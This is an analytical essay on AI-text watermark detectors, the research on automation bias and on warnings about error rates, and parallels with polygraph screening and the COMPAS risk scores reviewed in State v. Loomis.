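By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service. This would help a journalist who does not know which company's model made a text, but it could also increase false positives. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, about 9.6% of human texts would trigger at least one detector. A shared service could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence from each detector, but it would then miss more AI text. Alternatively, the code allows signatories to put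 a public signpost in the content that names the right detector, so that nobody has to run them all.

The code does little for the groups that WITNESS works with. Companies have to make their detectors available in the EU. A newsroom in Khartoum can use a tool that a company opens worldwide, but the code gives it no right to use one that the company restricts.

### Claude's watermark detector

Anthropic currently restricts access to its detector for text generated by its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported models watermark their text wherever Claude is offered, worldwide. The detector is in private preview, so organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic lists the same kinds of organisation as the code does, and also admits some businesses that need to check their own output. It plans to widen access over time.

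Claude's watermark is used worldwide, but Anthropic limits one category of access to the detector to "EU civil society groups". A human rights group in Ghana may therefore encounter watermarked text without qualifying for the detector in that category, though it might still qualify as a fact-checker or an independent researcher.

Anyone can use a separate, free tool to look for the signed metadata that Claude attaches to files. Anthropic's approach is thus nearly the same as OpenAI's, with a public check for signed files and a restricted one for watermarked text.

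Anthropic warns that a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text, perhaps to proofread or translate someone's own work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to tidy a release its staff wrote. A missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, because the passage may be too short, another company's model may have written it, or someone may have edited it heavily. With some older models, the watermark may also be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic gives no error rates alongside these warnings.

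### Universities on the list

Critics of public release most fear that a lecturer will treat a flag as proof of cheating. Limited access may not prevent this, because both the code and Anthropic's list allow access for educational organisations. Verification confirms that an applicant is a university, but not how it will use the result.

Because a watermark detector doesn't rely on a writer's style, the main danger comes from correct flags. Suppose a university lets students use AI to proofread their essays but not to write them. Of 1,000 essays, Claude has written 100 and proofread another 300. If the detector finds the watermark in 80% of both kinds and never flags an unmarked essay, it flags 320 essays. All 320 contain the watermark, but 240 belong to students who followed the rules, so three-quarters of the flags would be wrong as evidence of cheating.

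OpenAI deals with this by restricting what its text detector can be used for as well as who can use it, and bans checking students' essays. Anthropic's help page names no forbidden uses, though the company may set conditions when it grants access. The code is compatible with both policies, because it refers to a "legitimate need" without specifying whether checking coursework is one.

The code may even encourage large-scale checking. Companies that follow it must give educational institutions, among others, free use of their detectors with no cap on requests. A university that gained access for teaching could run every essay through the detector.

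A developer would find it hard to notice that its detector had led a lecturer to fail an honest student. To protect privacy, the code requires companies to delete submitted text as soon as the check is done and to keep only minimal records, such as traffic logs. From those, a company might spot somebody testing thousands of variations of a text, but it could not see what a lecturer did with a result. It would probably learn of the failed student only from a complaint, which the student could make only after finding out that the university had used the detector.

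Verified access still has advantages over the open web page of 2023. The developer knows which university is using the detector, can require it to tell students and consider other evidence, and can close the account if it breaks the agreement. The code also entitles users to a digitally signed copy of each result, with the time and an identifier computed from the submitted text. That would let a student check that the university had tested the right essay, although a signature could also make a weak result look more authoritative. All these protections depend on the conditions of access and on whether anyone enforces them, so admitting only educational organisations is not enough to secure them.

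### Claims about accuracy

American law also limits what a developer may say about a detector. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, and the company had built it for academic writing. Workado settled, and the FTC's order, which became final that August, bars the company from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence.

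An accuracy of 53% is close to guessing if half of the test texts came from AI. On such a set,

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

so a detector that is 53% accurate flags AI text only six percentage points more often than human text. The single figure does not reveal whether it flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. A university would need both rates to know how many honest students were at risk.

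OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, so it would have been 58.5% accurate on a set divided evenly between the two. That is hardly better than Workado's product, but OpenAI had published the rates and advised people not to rely on the tool. The rule that the FTC applied to Workado forbids false claims but lets developers release a detector this weak with an honest warning.

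## Whether warnings change how people use an unreliable tool

An honest warning may keep a developer out of trouble with the FTC, but it protects students only if it changes what lecturers do when they see a flag. In the formula for wrongful actions, a successful warning lowers r, the share of flags on which people act without other evidence. Defenders of release expect a stated error rate to make users more careful, while critics expect users to act on the results anyway, as OpenAI feared people were doing with its 2023 classifier. Psychologists have studied versions of this question since the 1990s, mostly with flight simulators and medical images.

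### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, even when the aid is wrong. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person does what the aid recommends even though other available evidence contradicts it. A lecturer who never checks unflagged essays will make omission errors. A lecturer who accuses a student because of a false flag, without reading the student's drafts on the university's server, makes a commission error.

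Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on both errors in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

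In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted every one. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

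These students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they had not simply forgotten the warning. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, and a statement about accuracy does little to change that feeling.

The aid still did more good than harm overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it was wrong. If people went on relying on the aid to the same degree as it got worse, the average gain per event would be

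0.127 × (1 − e) − 0.516 × e

where e is the share of events on which the aid errs. The gain disappears when e reaches about 20%. People might rely less on an aid that failed so often, so the figure is only a rough guide. It does show why over-reliance matters more for a tool that its developer knows to be unreliable than for a good one.

### Instructions, prompts and training

Skitka next tested ways to reduce the errors with 144 students, who used the simulator alone or in pairs. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others were told that they had to. A third group received the same order, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

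The students told that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those taught about the two errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor adding a second person had an effect, and none of the measures reduced omission errors.

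The prompt is the part of this experiment that most resembles a disclaimer printed beside a detector's score, so its failure counts against relying on such disclaimers. Unlike most disclaimers, which describe the tool's mistakes, the explanation that did help described the mistakes users make. Students who had heard it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

In a 2010 review of such research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training can still help, since in Skitka's study it cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. But a developer that puts a free tool on the web cannot make users complete training first.

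### Stating the error rate

More recent experiments have tested something closer to a developer's warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to act as clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Participants judged whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of cells. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

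In the first experiment, 175 students either read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 adults recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error, and half of them also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the kind of image the AI misjudged.

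| What participants read | Wrong answers with the AI on | Wrong answers after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy (students) | 29% | 19% |
| General warning that AI can err | About 17% | About 14% |
| No warning (online adults) | About 30% | About 28% |

So a short warning can have an effect, and in this task it was substantial. Warned participants did no worse when the AI was right, at least in the first experiment. The right-hand column also suggests that people who followed the AI's mistakes later repeated some of them without it, though among the students those differences could be due to chance.

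The evidence on how to word a warning is weaker. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error over accuracy, but the difference between their "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. Among the students, only the "20% wrong" group differed clearly from those who had read nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the assisted images. Earlier studies that they cite had conflicting results. Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how people used an aid for spotting letters. Kim and Song found that people were less willing to accept an AI's advice when given either figure than when given none, and that the wording made no difference.

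Knowing the error rate was not enough to keep people from following the AI's mistakes either. At the end of the first experiment, students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of any group's to the true figure of 17%, yet they had followed its mistakes most often. They may have worked out the rate only after making most of their decisions, which would be a reason to give a warning at the start.

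In a third experiment, with 243 people, Vicente and Matute added a group that read the general warning but had no AI. The warning partly protected people who used the AI, but they still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

All these participants could check the AI against the cells, just as Skitka's students could check the gauges. A lecturer who reads that a detector is often wrong and then rereads the essay sees the same fluent prose. Without drafts or earlier work to compare, the lecturer can become more reluctant to act on any flag but has no good way to tell which flags are false. None of these experiments tested a disclaimer beside an AI-text detector's score, and the effect there could be smaller than the table suggests.

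### Professionals given wrong advice

Professional knowledge protects people from a tool's errors less than one might expect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half of the doctors saw the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

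About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

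The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have prevented some mistakes. It also didn't test a specific warning shown beside the advice. It does show that doctors who were free to ignore the model were still vulnerable to serious error after general training about AI's faults, which was far longer than any disclaimer.

Radiologists in an earlier experiment did worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82%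 to 46%. Because the experiment gave the radiologists good reason to trust the tool, which a candid developer would avoid doing, these figures better reflect the risk of releasing a tool without a warning than with one.

A study of teachers is closer to the case of AI detectors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had already received five marks out of ten. Some teachers saw work that deserved eight, and others saw work that deserved two. A list beside the exercise showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the original mark and the other half that an AI system had.

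When teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, their own marks ended up about 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought the harsh mark came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%. When the mark they saw was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

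The difference was only about 0.3 of a mark, and the experiment tested a label rather than a warning. The direction of the effect is still worrying for detectors, because a false flag is a mistake that harms the student. When asked directly, the same teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade, and neutral on whether it could grade fairly. A lecturer's stated distrust of detectors is therefore weak evidence that the lecturer will overrule one.

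### When people see a tool fail

Other research has found the opposite problem, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when its forecasts were better than human ones. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, the same researchers later found that the aversion weakened when people had even a little control over an imperfect algorithm. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as doctors.

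A developer that is open about its tool's errors might therefore lose users who would have benefited from it. How much those users miss out on depends on the tool. A lecturer who ignored OpenAI's weak 2023 classifier would have missed very little, but a lecturer who ignored one of the better detectors of 2026 would miss a good deal of cheating.

Aversion and over-reliance can both occur because they arise in different circumstances. People in the aversion studies saw the algorithm fail, while the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten good suggestions before any bad ones. Vicente and Matute mention studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow it afterwards. Lecturers seldom find out who wrote an essay, so they seldom see a detector fail, and over-reliance seems the more likely problem for them.

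A developer could make failures more visible by showing each new user some human-written essays that the detector had wrongly flagged. A university could run the detector on essays from before 2022. Either would give lecturers some of the experience that makes people averse to a tool, though it might also put them off a detector good enough to be useful.

Lowering trust does not by itself improve judgment. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists relied on wrong advice only very slightly less than on correct advice. Those who trusted the system more were better at accepting correct advice that contradicted them but worse at resisting wrong advice. If a warning only reduces trust, it will probably keep users from following some wrong advice but also lead them to reject some useful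 advice.

Warnings may also affect who uses a tool. Careful lecturers might read the error rates and stop using the detector, leaving it to colleagues who never read them. The remaining users would then be more likely to act on a flag than the average user was before the warning, even if the total number of false accusations fell. Experiments that assign every participant to use a tool cannot detect this effect.

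### Designs that rely less on the warning

Users may overlook a disclaimer or be unable to act on it, so some researchers and critics would change what the tool shows or what its users must do. The table covers only the experiments described here.

| Design | Direct test with users? |
|---|---|
| No verdict when the evidence is weak | No, proposal only |
| A range in place of a single score | No, proposal only |
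| An explanation of the result | Yes, with mixed results |
| Advice on request, or after the user's own decision | Yes, with no significant overall gain |
| A required second source | No, though experimenters have tested instructions to verify |
| Showing the result to the person judged | No, proposal only |

A detector can decline to judge the kinds of text on which it performs badly. Short texts are obvious candidates. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) explains that they contain too little information about style and that detectors' accuracy drops sharply on them. Suppose half of 1,000 essays are short, and AI wrote a tenth of the short essays and a tenth of the long ones. A detector catches 80% of the long AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the long human ones, but it catches only 40% of the short AI essays and wrongly flags 10% of the short human ones. If it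 judges every essay, about 55% of its flags are right. If it judges only the long ones, about 90% are right, but it misses 20 short AI essays that it would otherwise have caught.

The arithmetic holds as long as the developer knows where the detector is weak, but how users would respond is less certain. Some may treat "no verdict" as mild suspicion, and others as clearance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who chose not to ask for it did better than those who saw it, but they did worse when the advice was right. Withholding verdicts therefore helps only if most of the withheld verdicts would have been wrong.

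Showing a range would address a different fault, the false precision of a result such as "98% AI-generated". If OpenAI's 2023 classifier had shown a range such as 24% to 74% for the chance that a flag was right, users could have seen that this chance depended on how many of the essays AI had written. Vicente and Matute's first experiment gives some reason to think people would use such numbers, but its participants saw one overall rate before they started, not a range for each case. A range calculated from the detector's own confidence would be less useful, because OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes extremely confident in wrong answers.

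*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) proposes that detectors explain their results. When a detector labels the US Constitution as AI-written, users conclude that it does not work. The paper suggests that they might be more forgiving if the detector indicated that it recognised the text, which an AI could have memorised. But the research on explanations that Vicente and Matute summarise is discouraging. Some studies found that explanations reduced over-reliance, others found that they increased it, and a recent meta-analysis found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. An explanation probably helps most when users can check it. Anyone can confirm that a text is the Constitution, but telling users that a student's phrasing is typical of AI only repeats the accusation more persuasively.

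Another approach is to have people decide before they see the tool's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people performed much worse at matching faces when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The other face-matching experiment tested three versions of this idea: advice on request, a similarity rating on request, and advice shown only when the AI disagreed with the person's decision. None significantly improved overall performance compared with showing the advice from the start. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. A lecturer who runs only suspicious essays through a detector may likewise be especially ready to believe a flag.

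Do wants universities to require a second source, so that a detector's score may "justify a closer look, never a verdict". The benefit of a second source depends on how much it adds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how common the evidence is with AI essays / how common it is with human essays)

If one essay in ten is AI-written, the odds that a given essay is AI-written are 1 to 9 before any check. OpenAI's classifier flagged AI-written text about 2.9 times as often as human text, so a flag raises the odds to about 0.32 to 1, or a 24% chance. If the lecturer also found something ten times as common in AI essays, perhaps a reference to a book that doesn't exist, the chance would rise to about 76%.

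That calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. A second detector that looks for the same features adds much less evidence than it appears to, and so does a lecturer who rereads the essay expecting to find signs of AI. Skitka's results are also a reason for caution, because neither an order to verify nor a second person watching the same screen had a significant effect. A university could go further than Skitka's instructions by refusing to open a case until someone has recorded evidence other than the score, but none of the experiments tested such a rule.

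The person being judged often has the best additional evidence. A student has drafts, notes and a memory of writing the essay, none of which the detector uses. Showing students the result would help correct harsh errors, which Goulas's teachers were slower to correct when an AI had supposedly made them, because students have good reason to challenge a false flag. It would not address false assurance, since few students would report that the detector had missed something. It would also favour students who keep drafts and argue well in the language of the hearing. If students could see results before handing in their work, they could evade the detector more easily.

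### Individual users and institutions

The experiments suggest that warning individuals before they start work can reduce how often they follow a tool's mistakes, at least when they can check the right answer. The warning does not bring the rate near zero, and attaching a reminder to verify to each result had no effect in the one experiment here that tested it.

Suppose a warning worked as well on lecturers as on Vicente and Matute's students, and cut the share of false flags they acted on from 29% to 13%. OpenAI's classifier would wrongly flag 810 of every 10,000 human essays, and lecturers would act on about 105 of those flags instead of 235. But if a free public release also led universities to check more than about 2.2 times as many essays, the extra checking would outweigh the benefit of the warning. Laboratory experiments can measure how a warning affects people's decisions, but not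 how much a public release would increase checking.

They also show the warning to the person who makes the decision. At a university, an administrator may read the developer's documentation, while a lecturer sees only the score and a disciplinary panel sees only the lecturer's statement that the essay was flagged. The warning can be lost at any of these steps. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues that responsible use requires institutional consensus rather than separate decisions by individual instructors. A university could lower r by forbidding accusations based on a score alone, even if its lecturers trusted the detector completely, as long as they obeyed the rule. It could also raise r by requiring staff to report every flag, however clearly the developer had warned them.

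Real consequences may also change behaviour. Participants in the face-matching experiments lost nothing by being wrong, which may have made them more willing to agree with the AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Using a statistical test, they could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers did not insert deliberate errors, so the trial does not show that doctors would have caught them, but it is a reason to doubt that laboratory rates of over-reliance apply directly at work.

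Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue may make teachers rely more on an algorithm or may prompt them to judge for themselves. An American judge who reads a written warning attached to a defendant's risk score also has a caseload, sentencing law and the prospect of an appeal to consider. Skitka's students had none of these to consider at the simulator.

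## Polygraphs and court risk scores

Courts and government agencies have used error-prone tools for decades, under caseloads and political pressure that are absent from laboratory experiments. Two of these tools have long public records. US federal agencies still use the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen their own staff, more than twenty years after a scientific committee told them not to rely on it for that purpose. American judges consult statistical risk scores about defendants, and Wisconsin's supreme court wrote the warnings that must accompany one of these scores in that state.

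### How an examiner scores a polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, so examiners compare the person's reactions to different questions. In a common format, they mix questions about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take a file home yesterday?", with comparison questions that make most people uneasy, such as "Have you ever betrayed a friend's trust?" In theory, a liar reacts more strongly to the questions about the investigation, and a truthful person reacts more strongly to the comparison questions.

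The examiner then compares the reactions to each pair of questions, often scoring the difference from −3 (a much stronger reaction to the relevant question) to +3 (a much stronger reaction to the comparison question). Under one widely used scheme, a total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, +6 or higher counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive. An agency can change these cut-offs, just as a developer can change the threshold of a text detector.

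An honest person who fears being disbelieved may react as a liar would, a weakness in the theory that better equipment cannot remove. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council's review of the research, found some evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe to be guilty, may show the reactions that examiners expect from liars. If so, false positives fall more heavily on people who are already under suspicion.

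The committee used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four simulated employee screening. The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have not trained to beat them. It also thought the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in real investigations.

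Screening is harder because there is no particular event to ask about. An examiner might ask whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and the employee may not know whether some half-remembered conversation counts.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what this means for an employer, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, including ten spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An index of 0.90 means that, nine times in ten, a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The committee considered this accuracy higher than the research justified.

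| Among 10,000 employees | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

At the sensitive threshold, an agency would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for each spy it caught. At the strict threshold, it would suspect far fewer people but miss most of the spies. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency could reach 99.9% by declaring everyone loyal.

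The agency also learns very little from a pass. One in 1,000 of all the employees tested is a spy, compared with about one in 1,245 of those who pass at the strict threshold.

The committee called this an unacceptable choice for the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. It concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use" in screening federal employees. It said that if agencies used the test at all, they should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate in detail, not as grounds for acting against an employee.

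Even that advice is hard to follow. Doctors who screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests usually have a more accurate second test for people who test positive. The committee noted that no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. An investigator can search for evidence that an employee is a spy, but may never find proof that the employee is not one.

### Private employers and the government

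Congress had already barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants and staff, through the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. The Act makes exceptions for some security and drug companies, and for investigations of theft and similar losses where the employer reasonably suspects the person tested. Even then, an employer may not dismiss or discipline someone because of the test alone.

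In the formula for wrongful actions, the act reduces N, the number of people tested, and directly limits r, the share of failed tests that employers act on without other evidence.

The act exempts federal, state and local governments, so it still lets them use polygraphs to test employees who may lose a security clearance, and with it a career, after a bad result.

Federal polygraph screening continued after the 2003 report. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its programme in light of the report, and the department narrowed its testing in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding and abolishing the programme among Congress's options.

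Federal agencies have since turned to polygraphs to find leakers. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI both tested staff while looking for people who had talked to the press. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon tested several dozen people, including some of the country's most senior officers, after news organisations published secret details of American weapons stockpiles. Two sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). The Pentagon tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, one part of the military's headquarters staff, according to Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026).

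A clean result like this proves little. Suppose that 50 people took the test and one of them was the leaker. At the error rates in the committee's sensitive example, about eight honest officials would fail, so a result with no failures would be extremely unlikely. At the strict rates, everyone would pass about two times in three, compared with about four times in five if the group had no leaker. The Pentagon would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the leaker was in the group. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the examiners asked about a particular leak, and polygraphs probably do better on such questions than in general screening.

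### A test that works because people believe in it

Supporters can defend the polygraph without showing that it is accurate, because people who expect a test may behave better and people who think the machine will expose them may confess. The National Research Council committee accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value for deterring violations, prompting admissions and discouraging unsuitable applicants. It added that this value comes from what people believe about the test, which is separate from how well it works.

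This defence gives an agency a reason not to warn its employees honestly about the error rates, since showing them the table of ten spies would weaken the deterrent. OpenAI, by contrast, could publish the error rates of its text classifier and still get the feedback it hoped for.

The people an agency most wants to catch are the least likely to be fooled about how accurate a polygraph is. A trained foreign agent can read the same research as the committee and may learn countermeasures, which are mental or physical techniques for altering the body's reactions. The committee found that some countermeasures can work in the laboratory. Deterrence may therefore work best on ordinary employees who might be careless with documents.

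Confessions are real evidence, but they are hard to attribute to the polygraph because some people would have confessed in an ordinary interview. A fair test would need a comparison group questioned without a polygraph. Examiners may also draw out admissions to minor acts that have little to do with the question. The committee saw no sign that any agency had clear, settled criteria for judging answers to screening questions, so a count of admissions is weak evidence about security.

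The committee worried more that officials would share the belief in the polygraph that makes it useful. If they trusted it too much, they might neglect other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigation of staff. They might also lose skilled employees, either to false positives or because people did not want to risk one. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years with the CIA, is similarly wary in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* of the certainty the tests can seem to offer.

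An agency may also value polygraph tests for the message they send to staff. Schneid (2026) observes in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* that the 2026 tests showed how far the Defense Department would go to stop leaks. Tests can send that message even if they catch nobody, which helps explain why evidence about their accuracy has had so little effect on their use.

### What COMPAS reports

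Risk scores entered the courts with a better scientific reputation than polygraphs. Their supporters hoped that statistics would make decisions more consistent and keep low-risk people out of jail. Northpointe (now equivant) designed COMPAS, one of the best-known scores, to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan treatment.

The software uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime. A separate part of its report covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. Each score ranks the defendant relative to a comparison group. An eight means that people with a similar record reoffend more often than most others in that group, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending.

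Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. It expected staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override the score when they did.

Northpointe treats the way it weighs these facts as a trade secret, but some outside research suggests that its method may add little accuracy over simpler models. In one study of parolees, a model with only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

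### Error rates by race

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The reporters did not need the software, because they obtained the scores through a public-records request and checked court records to see which people the police had charged with new crimes over the following two years.

Among defendants who did not reoffend in that time, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of black defendants had received a low score.

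Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 59% of the white ones. Statisticians call a score calibrated when people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. Northpointe used a rougher version of this test, comparing positive predictive values, which were similar for both groups.

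Both sets of figures are correct. They answer different questions, and arithmetic prevents most tools from satisfying both sides at once. The definitions of the error rates imply that, within any group,

FPR = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

where b is the share of the group who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

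Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 400 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its flags are right in each group. In the first group it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second it flags 400 people, including 160 of the 600 who don't reoffend, a rate of about 27%. A developer could equalise those rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then flags would no longer be equally likely to be right in both. Only a perfect tool, or groups with equal base rates, would avoid this conflict.

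In the Broward data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure, which counts new charges rather than crimes. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, the recorded rates will exaggerate the difference in behaviour, and a score can look calibrated because it accurately predicts who will be charged.

A judge interpreting one score may care most about calibration, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which measures how often people like him are wrongly rated dangerous. A developer could honestly publish either number in a warning and leave out the one that matters more to someone else.

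### The warnings in State v. Loomis

Seven weeks after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The state had accused the defendant, Eric Loomis, of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that gave him high scores on all three risk measures.

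That report already contained a warning against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor still listed Loomis's high scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and cited the risk tools, his record on supervision and the seriousness of the crime when ruling out probation. Loomis received two consecutive sentences, with six years of confinement in total.

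Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not examine the secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. All the justices who took part upheld the sentence. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the court's main opinion, says that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers attached to his assessment and argue that the score was wrong. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

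The court then required every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment to list these limits, together with five cautions:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
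- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it against Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

These cautions reach the person making the decision, which a notice on a developer's website may never do. But they contain no error rates. In the experiments by Vicente and Matute, the students who followed the fewest of the AI's wrong recommendations had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong. A Wisconsin judge reads that studies have "raised questions" and has to guess whether to discount the score, by how much, and in which cases.

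The permitted use is also hard to separate from the forbidden one. A judge may give the score some weight in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community, and for many defendants that decision determines whether they go to prison.

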